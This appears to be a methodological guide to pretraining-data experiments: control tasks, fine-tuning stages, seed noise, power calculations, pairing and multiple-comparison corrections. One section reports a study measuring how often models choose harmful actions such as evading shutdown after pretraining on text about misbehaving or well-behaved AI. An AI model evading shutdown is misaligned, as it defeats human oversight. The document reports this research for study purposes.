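A target task tests the skill that the data change should affect, and a control task tests something it should leave alone. Suppose a corpus of exam-like chemistry pages adds 3 points on a chemistry exam. If it also adds 3 points on a history exam, the model has probably improved in general, but if the history score stays the same, the gain is specific to chemistry. The 39 extra benchmarks in the BETR study served partly as control tasks.

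O'Brien and colleagues used several control tasks. The table compares their unfiltered model with one trained on data from the lighter of their two filters. All figures are percentages or percentage points. The last column gives the difference after they trained both models further on the same multiple-choice questions.

| Benchmark | Unfiltered | Filtered | Difference | Difference after further training |
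|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, 868 questions (target) | 43.6 | 33.9 | −9.7 | −9.8 |
| MMLU | 45.7 | 44.7 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| PIQA | 76.6 | 76.7 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Lambada | 51.9 | 54.1 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| HellaSwag | 55.2 | 55.8 | +0.6 | 0.0 |

The filter lowered the target score by nearly 10 points and barely changed the others, so the drop does not reflect a general loss of ability. The researchers also scored MMLU's school and college biology questions separately from its non-biology questions. A control this closely related to the target can show whether the filter removed ordinary biology along with the dangerous kind.

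Subtracting the change on the control test from the change on the target test is only a rough guide, because tests differ in how strongly they respond to general improvement. Suppose an exam-like corpus adds 3 points in chemistry, the target, and 1 in history, the control. Subtraction gives a chemistry-specific gain of 2 points. But if training the control model for longer adds 6 points in chemistry and 2 in history, the chemistry exam is three times as sensitive to general improvement, which then explains both of the corpus's gains. Checkpoints from the control run provide this comparison with almost no extra compute.

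### Training on the test task

Many developers now add practice material for benchmarks to their pretraining data, such as instructions with answers or web pages rewritten as questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. It differs from contamination because the model doesn't have to see any of the actual test questions.

To measure its effect, they compared models trained before and after November 2023, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They fitted the formula

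A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which scores leave chance level and r is the chance score. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data and fitted the formula again. The table gives the size of the gap in points. None of the gaps below 2 points was statistically significant.

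| Test | Gap before common fine-tuning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, cloze format | 0.1 | – |
| ARC Challenge, lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, cloze format | 1.2 | – |
| HellaSwag, lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models' lead disappeared once all the models had had the same practice. On ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models were ahead only when the prompt listed the options with letters, not when the same questions were in cloze format. On MMLU, switching to the cloze format cut their lead from about 7 points to less than 1. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more, which helps explain why equal practice removed their lead.

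The researchers also checked the correction by creating the problem on purpose. They fine-tuned copies of some older models on the task data, which put the copies 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 ahead on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned both groups on that data, and the gaps fell to 0.6 points.

The correction can easily be applied to an experiment on pretraining data by fine-tuning every arm on the same task data before testing it. But this can remove the effect the experiment is meant to measure. For MMLU, the fine-tuning data consisted of about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, which mainly teach the format. For GSM8K, it consisted of about 600,000 mathematics problems, which teach mathematics. If one corpus had made a model better at arithmetic, this much practice could let a model trained on the other corpus catch up. Equal scores after fine-tuning would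 then show that practice can replace what the corpus taught, not that the corpus taught only the format.

The correction also works only if fine-tuning lasts until more training on the task would no longer help. Otherwise, a model that already trained on it during pretraining keeps its advantage.

O'Brien and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by fine-tuning on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions, first removing any that their filter flagged. The models could then practise the format without learning the missing biology. The gap on the target test stayed at almost 10 points, so unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions can't explain the filtered model's low score.

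### Effects that survive fine-tuning

Many developers end pretraining with a stage called mid-training, which uses a smaller selection of better data. Most developers then post-train the model, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations or worked solutions. The next step may be direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers such as correct solutions.

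The hardest test for an effect of pretraining data is whether it persists after every model is trained on the missing data. Researchers at the data company DatologyAI ran this test in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), using 300 million tokens of specialised text on music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, with the specialised text making up 0 to 5% of the total. They then fine-tuned each model on the same specialised text until its loss on held-out text stopped falling. Models whose pretraining included the text still ended with a lower loss, by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. They also scored up to 6 points higher on mathematics questions and up to 4 points higher on music theory.

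These gains are modest, but the test was unusually strict. They also come from a company with a commercial interest in pretraining data. The gains probably come from less overfitting. A model trained only on a small collection soon starts to memorise it, but when the same text is mixed with web pages, the model can see it dozens of times and still learn from it.

*Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects from an experiment at NVIDIA. The researchers pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. One model trained only on general text. For the other three, 20% of the tokens came from worked problems in mathematics, science and code. One of these models used a small set with long, careful solutions, another used a large, varied set of uneven quality, and the third used both. The researchers then fine-tuned all four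 models on the small set and applied reinforcement learning to two of them. The table shows average scores.

| Worked problems in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Small, careful set | 55.0 | 37.3 | – |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 | – |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

The tests changed between stages and became harder after pretraining, so only scores in the same column are comparable. The model with both sets scored 11 points above the baseline after pretraining, 21 after fine-tuning and 19 after reinforcement learning. Doubling the baseline's fine-tuning raised its average only to 34.0, still below the weakest of the other three models.

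Part of the wider gap comes from the baseline getting worse. The researchers tested the models on MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, at the first and last stages, though with different prompts at each stage. The baseline's average on the two benchmarks fell from 47.1 to 38.9, while the average of the model with both sets rose from 54.5 to 64.9. Fine-tuning on long solutions apparently harmed the baseline because it hadn't trained on such solutions before, and helped the other model, which had.

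In the last two rows, adding the small set to the large one made no difference after pretraining but raised the score by 4.3 points after fine-tuning. Akter and colleagues interpret this as a latent benefit of high-quality data. However, they fine-tuned on the same small set, so the model pretrained on both sets was trained again on examples it had already seen. Repetition also complicates the comparison between the small and large sets. A fifth of 1 trillion tokens is about 167,000 tokens for each of the small set's 1.2 million examples, so the model given the small set must have seen each example many times.

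Filtered knowledge was also slow to return when O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, far longer than models in which the researchers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles soon undid the suppression in those models but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models could still use the dangerous information when the prompt included a passage containing it, so filtering had removed the knowledge without impairing their reading ability.

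### Pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning

An effect of pretraining data may appear only after reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) demonstrated this with 100-million-parameter models and artificial word problems. Each problem had one of two settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, and needed 2 to 20 arithmetic operations. The pretraining data included the first setting at every level of difficulty, but the second only in the easiest problems. The researchers varied how common the easy problems in the second setting were, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on both settings at all levels.

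Reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to the second setting when that setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. None of the models had seen hard problems in the second setting before reinforcement learning, so testing them on those problems before that stage might have shown little difference between them.

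In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with up to 10 operations, then divided a fixed amount of further compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Spending most of that compute on mid-training and a little on reinforcement learning gave the best first-attempt accuracy on problems of that difficulty. Heavy reinforcement learning was better for problems with 15 to 20 operations. Which of two pretraining corpora performs better could similarly depend on the post-training recipe.

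On problems no harder than those in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the share solved at the first attempt but not the share solved at least once in 128 attempts. The model became more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. If an experimenter reports only the first-attempt score, readers can't tell greater reliability from a new ability.

These are very small models working on one artificial kind of problem, so the 1% threshold may not apply elsewhere.

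### Text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining data can also affect a model's behaviour as an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to misbehave from text about misbehaving AI. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For two of the models, about 1% of the training data consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. Each test question describes such a situation and offers an acceptable and a harmful action, such as obeying or evading a shutdown. The table shows how often the raw models chose the harmful action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not the second.

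| Pretraining corpus | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The effect was smaller afterwards but still large. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time on the first set, compared with 9% for the model trained with documents about well-behaved AI.

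The model trained with documents about badly behaved AI was the worst of the four before post-training but better than the ordinary model afterwards. An experimenter's decision to recommend these documents could therefore depend on which stage they tested. One possible explanation is that post-training corrects bad behaviour more easily when the model has already learned to recognise it. But there was only one run per corpus, and the initial increase from 45% to 51% did not extend to the second set of questions, so the results from both stages need repeating.

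Scores on the control tasks changed too. After post-training, the model trained with documents about well-behaved AI averaged 45% on seven ordinary benchmarks, against 49% for the ordinary model. Lower ability is unlikely to explain its good behaviour, because the behaviour test has two options and a model that understood the questions less well would score closer to 50%.

Such documents may not have to appear throughout pretraining. Tice and colleagues trained another model on them only in an extra 1 billion tokens at the end. After post-training, it chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them from the start. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a bigger advantage for starting early. They inserted short moral comments into about 10% of their documents, either throughout pretraining or only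 in mid-training, and post-trained every model identically. The early version made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas, by about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and 19 points for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. But the late version was at least as good at resisting prompts designed to make it break its rules.

The studies may have reached different results because Tice's documents described the situations in the test, while Minder's dilemmas were new to the model. The gains in Minder's study also shrank when the post-training data didn't match the comments' values and style, so the gains depended on later training as well as the corpus.

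### When later training erases the difference

Other effects disappear quickly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 3,000 synthetic documents that presented compassion for animals favorably. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, while a version trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. After further fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples, the advantage was gone. The paper also lists survival through ordinary fine-tuning among its contributions, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The researchers trained a small set of extra weights on a finished model, so the experiment doesn't show that an effect built up over a whole pretraining run would fade as fast.

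More pretraining can have the same effect. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) gave models a short first stage of training on either ordinary language or an artificial language of matched brackets, then pretrained them as usual. Early on, ordinary language gave by far the larger advantage. After 30 million words of pretraining, about 80% of that advantage came from a single circuit, a small group of connected parts in the network. Models without the first stage later formed a similar circuit, and by 300 million words the best bracket-trained model had the larger advantage. Anyone who stopped comparing at 30 million words would have picked the wrong first stage for a longer run. Comparing the arms at several checkpoints shows whether a gap is closing.

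Two arms can also look alike after fine-tuning but respond differently to further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that differ only in the last stretch of pretraining text. After supervised fine-tuning trained them all to refuse certain requests, the same DPO or reinforcement learning weakened this behavior by different amounts. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible reason. In its simplified mathematical model, mixing the later training data into pretraining changes the features the network starts from, which affects how much it retains.

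### Which stage to test

The raw model is the natural one to test when the question is what a model learned from its corpus, as in the similarity hypothesis, because any later training adds its own data and may hide the difference between arms. However, comparing raw models is misleading if one arm's corpus contains more question-and-answer text than the other's and the experimenter doesn't count format as part of similarity. The comparison is uninformative if both arms score at chance. In either case, the experimenter should fine-tune both arms on the same data before testing them. A developer choosing a corpus for a finished assistant should test after the post-training that the assistant will receive.

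Testing at both stages is the best default because the two results together are more informative than either alone, and fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all their models in about 10,000 processor-hours, while each of Tice's pretraining runs took about 20,000 on the same type of processor.

| Raw models | After the same fine-tuning | Likely explanation |
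|---|---|---|
| Differ | Differ | The corpus taught something that the fine-tuning did not replace |
| Differ | Equal | The fine-tuning taught the same thing, either the format or the skill itself |
| Equal | Differ | The raw test was too insensitive, or the corpus changed how well the model learns from fine-tuning |
| Equal | Equal | The corpus had no effect, or one too small for either test to detect |

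The second row is ambiguous unless the fine-tuning data leaves out the subject of the test. The chemistry team could fine-tune both arms on multiple-choice questions about history and law. If the exam-like arm then lost its lead on the chemistry exam, the lead probably came from familiarity with the format, since neither arm would have learned any chemistry from the fine-tuning.

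## How many runs are needed to see an effect

Suppose the exam-like arm leads the control by one point on the chemistry exam. The lead may come from the corpus or from chance, since two models trained on the same corpus rarely get the same score. Run-to-run noise is the spread in scores among runs that differ only in seed or hardware randomness. Few comparisons of large models measure it. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that training with several seeds is uncommon in pretraining research at this scale, and cites two comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that ran each method once.

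### Where the noise comes from

| Source of noise | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | More seeds |
| Data order | More seeds, if the seed also changes the order |
| Hardware randomness | More runs |
| The checkpoint chosen | Averaging the scores of the last several checkpoints |
| The finite set of test questions | More questions, and the same questions for every arm |

Hardware adds noise because processors working in parallel can add up the same numbers in a different order each time. This changes the rounding, and training can amplify the tiny resulting differences. Using the same number and type of processors in both arms stops this noise from favouring one arm, though the noise remains.

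Fixing only the starting weights or only the data order barely reduces the spread in loss between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models in three sets of five runs. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. The paper concludes that a small amount of instability is enough to produce most of the spread. If the variances from the two sources had added, varying both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105, although estimates from five runs are rough.

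The choice of checkpoint matters more on some tests than others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba et al., 2026) compared models that were first trained briefly on artificial bracket sequences with models that skipped this stage. For one 500-million-parameter model, the first stage added 2.93 points on the grammar test BLiMP at the final checkpoint, but the difference was −0.28 when averaged over the last six checkpoints. Across 12 combinations of model size and corpus, switching from the final checkpoint to the six-checkpoint average reversed the sign of the BLiMP result in six cases, but never reversed the sign for the average of ten other benchmarks.

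Averaging checkpoints doesn't increase the number of runs. An unlucky set of starting weights affects every checkpoint of the same run, so *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats checkpoints as repeated measurements of one run.

### Why more questions cannot replace more runs

A test score estimates what the model would score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. If accuracy is near 50%, the standard error of this estimate is 50/√N points for a test of N questions. Suppose that runs on the same corpus also vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The two errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

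| Questions | Error from the questions | Error from the run | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 1.87 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Extra questions make one model's score more precise, but the experiment tests a corpus, and training on the same corpus could produce many different models. Averaging the scores of four models on 10,000 questions reduces the combined error to 0.71, which is lower than a single model could reach with any number of questions.

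*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that adding questions beyond the first 1,000 did little to improve some benchmarks. A sample of 300 ARC-Easy questions had less checkpoint noise than a set of about 30,000 questions written by a language model.

### Measured noise at different model sizes

The most detailed public record for small models is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a set of 50 Pythia runs with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches. The paper reports that accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two 410-million-parameter runs. Their training loss spiked suddenly, and at least one of their benchmark scores was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size.

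Ten runs are too few to estimate reliably how often odd runs occur, but if two in ten are odd, an arm with three seeds would contain at least one about half the time. The experimenter should decide beforehand what to do with such runs. Dropping them because of low test scores would bias the comparison, and even a rule based on loss spikes could bias it if one corpus makes spikes more likely.

Runs with similar accuracy can also give different answers. On the easier benchmarks, agreement between seeds on individual questions was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two arms get different questions right, that alone is not evidence that their corpora caused the difference.

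Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied larger models in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the starting weights. The table gives some of their results in percentage points. Both error columns are averages over 21 checkpoints, and the last column comes from the paper's 95% confidence intervals.

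| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation among runs | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, lettered options | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
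| MMLU, cloze format | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.4 |

The runs usually differ by less than you would expect from the question error, because all ten models answer the same questions and agree on many of them. But the lettered version of MMLU had more noise among runs than from its questions, despite being the largest test here. The models were still guessing on it. The cloze version of the same questions had less than half as much noise among runs, which is another reason to use that format for weak models.

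The balance can differ in other settings. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which repeated fine-tuning rather than pretraining, found that variation between training runs was about twice the usual error from test questions. In DataDecide, a set of models trained on 25 corpora, standard deviations across seeds reach about two points.

Averages over several benchmarks vary less between runs than scores on single benchmarks. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training on three separate sets of data. The ten-benchmark average had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, while scores on CommonsenseQA differed by up to 1.7 points. Complete reruns would probably vary more, because these three shared the first 90% of training. In Yamaguchi's study, three complete runs of a 3-billion-parameter model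 averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across four groups of tasks.

Loss on ordinary text varies even less between runs. In five runs of a 50-million-parameter model, *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.01 for loss on C4 and 0.24 for average loss on downstream tasks. Two models can therefore differ clearly in C4 loss without differing clearly in downstream loss.

### Signal and noise

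Since few teams can train ten copies of a large model, Heineman and colleagues looked for a cheaper measure. They define noise as the standard deviation of a benchmark score over the last n checkpoints of a single run, divided by the average score. Signal is the largest difference between any two models in a group trained with similar compute, divided by the group's average score:

signal-to-noise ratio = [(highest − lowest) / average across models] / [standard deviation / average across checkpoints]

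For models with about 1.5 billion parameters, TriviaQA had a signal of 0.411 and noise of 0.015, a ratio of about 28. The ratio for MBPP, a test of short Python programs, was 0.88, so the relative gap between the best and worst models was smaller than the ordinary fluctuation between checkpoints of one run.

The researchers trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each to test whether checkpoint noise can stand in for noise between runs. Ten differed only in starting weights and ten only in data order. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise explained 82% of the variation in noise from starting weights and 86% of the variation in noise from data order. Checkpoint noise is therefore a good guide to which benchmarks are noisy, but it doesn't give the standard deviation needed to plan an experiment, because two quantities can be closely correlated without being equal.

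The next table gives checkpoint noise for the OLMo 2 models as a percentage of the average score. At a score of 60, noise of 1.4% is about 0.8 points.

| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| MMLU | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval | 12.4 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
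| GSM8K | 15.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

The sharp fall on GSM8K and HumanEval is partly due to higher scores, since the same fluctuation in points is a smaller percentage of a higher average.

Changing the measure can help more than changing the benchmark. Replacing accuracy with bits per byte raised the signal-to-noise ratio of 1-billion-parameter models from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP and from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K. Bits per byte is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The Olmo 3 developers later used signal-to-noise analysis to build their own set of tests (Heineman, 2026, *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*).

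The signal depends on the best and worst models in the group, which may differ far more than two arms of one experiment do. A benchmark with a high signal-to-noise ratio can therefore still be too noisy to detect the effect of a small change to the data.

### Calculating the number of runs

Let σ be the standard deviation among runs on one corpus, δ the true effect and n the number of runs per arm. Each arm's average has a variance of σ²/n, so the standard error of the difference between two independent arms is

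SE = σ √(2/n)

To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. Observed differences scatter around δ, and 80% of them are above δ − 0.84 SE. An 80% chance of detecting the effect, known as 80% power, therefore requires δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, or δ = 2.80 SE. Solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.80² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ²

With σ = 1 point, detecting a 1-point effect takes 16 runs per arm, or 32 in total. A half-point effect takes 63 per arm, because halving the effect quadruples the number of runs.

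The formula assumes that σ is known. With few runs, the experimenter has to estimate it from the same data and apply a t-test, which demands a larger difference to allow for the uncertainty. This table gives the smallest effect detectable with 80% power when σ is 1 point:

| Runs per arm | Formula | After estimating σ from the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
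| 16 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

By Madaan's figures, detecting a 1-point effect would take about 3 runs per arm on PIQA, 10 on ARC Challenge, 20 on HumanEval and 73 on COPA. These are probably slight underestimates, because the ten models were all trained on their data in the same order.

A pilot study can estimate σ, but a small pilot estimates it poorly. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval for σ spans about 0.5 to 6 times the measured standard deviation. With ten runs, it narrows to about 0.7 to 1.8 times.

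The arms may also have different amounts of noise. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports slightly larger differences among seeds when models train on the same data many times. Welch's t-test allows for unequal noise, and the sample-size formula then uses the sum of the two arms' variances in place of 2σ².

Large effects can be detected with few runs. *ReScraper* (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models on two versions of a web corpus, with five seeds for each version. The average scores were 15.4 and 14.2 on a 100-point scale, with standard deviations of about 0.4, and the worst run on the better corpus beat the best run on the other. The formula gives about two runs per arm for an effect of this size, although a t-test would need more.

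Running too few seeds also makes statistically significant effects look too large. Suppose the true effect is 1 point, σ is 1 and each arm has three runs. Even if σ is known, the experiment has only a 23% chance of a significant result, and any significant measured gain is at least 1.6 points.

### Reading a one-point win from one seed

Suppose a paper reports that corpus A beat corpus B by one point, with one run each. If σ is 1 point, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.41 points. Even if the corpora were equally good, a gap of at least one point in either direction would occur 48% of the time. The 95% interval for the true effect runs from −1.8 to +3.8 points, so the result favours A only slightly and is compatible with a substantial loss as well as a large gain.

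A one-point win is stronger evidence on a benchmark whose scores vary less between seeds. With Madaan's σ of 0.21 for HellaSwag, a gap of at least one point would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons, while on COPA it would arise in about three out of four. If σ isn't available for the benchmark and model size being tested, a one-point win is best treated as a reason to run more seeds.

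### Pairing runs

An experimenter can sometimes save runs by pairing them, which means giving both arms the same starting weights and data order and then analysing the difference within each pair. If a particular seed is lucky in both arms, the luck cancels. *FlowCred* (2026) gives the variance of the average difference over n pairs, which for two arms with equal noise becomes

variance = 2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

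The number of pairs needed is 15.7 σ²(1 − ρ)/δ², where ρ is the correlation between the paired scores. If σ and δ are both 1 point, a correlation of zero requires 16 pairs, the same number of runs per group as without pairing. A correlation of 0.75 requires 4 pairs, and a correlation of −0.5 requires 24. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) studied economic simulations and also found that pairing helped only when the outcomes were positively correlated.

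Pairing also raises the threshold for significance, because the test estimates the noise from n differences instead of 2n separate scores. With three pairs, the mean difference has to reach 4.30 standard errors to be significant at the two-sided 5% level, compared with 2.78 for three independent runs per arm.

When the arms share most of their documents, the experimenter can keep the shared documents in the same positions and replace only the rest. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) matched both data order and starting weights within each pair of runs in its experiments on repeated text. In one comparison, every model saw the same number of total tokens and unique tokens, but one arm concentrated the repetition on fewer samples. Across six pairs, this concentration raised the loss by 0.0039 bits per byte, with a 95% interval of 0.0033 to 0.0045.

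When paired runs share less, their scores may not stay correlated. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) tested how much of a seed's effect on the score comes from its starting weights and how much from its data order. It combined the starting weights of each of ten seeds with the data order of every other seed and pretrained all 90 combinations. A seed's original score had almost no correlation with the average score of its starting weights under other data orders (−0.12) or with the average score of its data order under other starting weights (0.02). Each combination was run only once, and the study measured generalisation after fine-tuning, so other measures may behave differently. Still, runs that share starting weights but not data order could fail to make useful pairs.

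Plotting one arm's scores against the other's, with one point per seed, shows whether pairing helps. It does if the points rise together and the variance of the differences is well below the sum of the two arms' variances. In Yamaguchi's three pairs, the bracket stage raised the average score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Those gains vary less than the baseline scores, which is encouraging, but three pairs are too few to establish a correlation. Even with ten pairs of unrelated scores, chance can produce any correlation between about −0.6 and 0.6. It is safer to estimate the correlation ρ in a pilot study and choose the analysis before seeing the main results.

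### Two corpora and two seeds

"Paired" can also mean a looser kind of matching. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (Vaira, Chavales and Nugues, 2026) compared the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with BabyLM 2026, a mixture that includes speech to children, dialogue and simple Wikipedia articles. The researchers matched the corpora in size, at 10 million and 37 million words, and trained the same kinds of model on each with the same recipe and the same two seed numbers. Some of the models were students, which learned from the predictions of larger teacher models as well as from the text.

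This gave 20 comparisons. BabyLM scored higher on BLiMP in all 20, while Britannica scored higher on Entity Tracking in 18. Entity Tracking tests whether a model can follow objects through a series of moves. The table shows BabyLM's score minus Britannica's for some of the models.

| Model | BLiMP, first seed | BLiMP, second seed | Entity Tracking, first seed | Entity Tracking, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
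| Main student, 10 million words | +7.1 | +8.2 | −22.3 | −17.0 |
| Student with a different pair of teachers, 10 million | +6.9 | +6.4 | −22.6 | −5.5 |
| Student without teachers, 10 million | +6.9 | +9.0 | −3.0 | +6.5 |
| GPT-2 teacher, 37 million | +10.2 | +9.6 | −13.7 | +7.4 |

The BLiMP result is convincing because it is large and hardly changes with the seed or the type of model. BabyLM's text also produced 37% more training tokens, but BabyLM still led when the researchers limited four of its 10-million-word models to the same number of training steps as their Britannica counterparts. The direction of the Entity Tracking result is fairly consistent, but its size depends heavily on the seed.

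The seed numbers probably did little to correlate the pairs. The texts were entirely different, and each corpus had its own tokenizer, so even identical starting weights would have corresponded to different words. Two seeds can't test this, because a line always fits two points perfectly.

The main student's results also show why many test questions cannot replace many runs. On Entity Tracking, the 95% interval from resampling the test questions was −25.0 to −19.2 for the first seed and −19.8 to −14.0 for the second. Each interval excludes the other seed's result. A t-interval based on the two seeds runs from −53 to +14, because two runs give such a poor estimate of the noise. The same calculation for BLiMP gives 0.5 to 14.7. The evidence for a real difference therefore comes mostly from agreement across models. That agreement is weaker evidence than 20 independent experiments would provide,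 because the students learned from teachers in the same comparison and every model used the same sample of documents from its corpus.

### Many benchmarks and many mixtures

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive among many benchmarks, but with few runs it can make real effects much harder to detect. Chai and Xiong applied it to 20 comparisons with three pairs each, which raised the threshold from 4.30 standard errors to 19.96. They could not show that any of their preferred repetition counts was better than both its neighbours.

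The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected fraction of false positives among the results declared significant. To apply it to m tests, sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × k/m, where k is its position in the list. That result and all those before it count as significant. Suppose ten benchmarks give these p-values:

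0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018, 0.030, 0.041, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60, 0.85

Six of the p-values are below 0.05, but only the first passes the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the first four, because 0.018 is below its limit of 0.020 and every later value is above its limit. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for benchmarks worth studying further, while Bonferroni is better when a single false claim would be a serious problem. The standard guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg assumes the tests are independent or positively related, which may not hold if a corpus improves some skills while worsening others.

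Permutation tests can account for correlations between benchmarks. The experimenter shuffles the arm labels among the runs, keeping each run's benchmark scores together, and records the largest standardised difference on any benchmark. Repeating this for every possible shuffle shows how large that difference tends to be when the arm has no effect on scores. Shuffling whole runs also preserves the correlations between tasks, which Petty and colleagues lost by shuffling each task separately.

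A permutation test can only produce a small p-value if there are enough runs. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so with three runs per arm the two-sided p-value can never be below 0.10. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about a similar rank test. The minimum falls to 0.029 with four runs per arm and 0.008 with five.

Trying many mixtures creates the same problem, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as quality. If ten mixtures are equally good and σ is 1 point, the best of ten single runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) compares ways of choosing documents to train models on longer texts. The winning method kept its lead across three seeds, but another method that was slightly ahead of two others in a single run fell behind both. The best remedy is to retrain the apparent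 winner and the baseline with new seeds and compare them using only the new runs.

An experimenter can avoid much of this by choosing one main comparison before training begins. The chemistry team might choose the average probability of the right answer on its exam, fix the number of seeds, set a rule for failed runs, and treat all other benchmarks as exploratory. It should also decide what size of effect would be too small to matter. Chai and Xiong set this limit at 0.005 bits per byte in a comparison of two model sizes. One of their secondary results had an interval of −0.0093 to +0.0032. The interval includes zero, so the result doesn't establish a difference, but it also extends past −0.005, so it doesn't rule out a difference large enough to matter.

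## Experiments inside one training run

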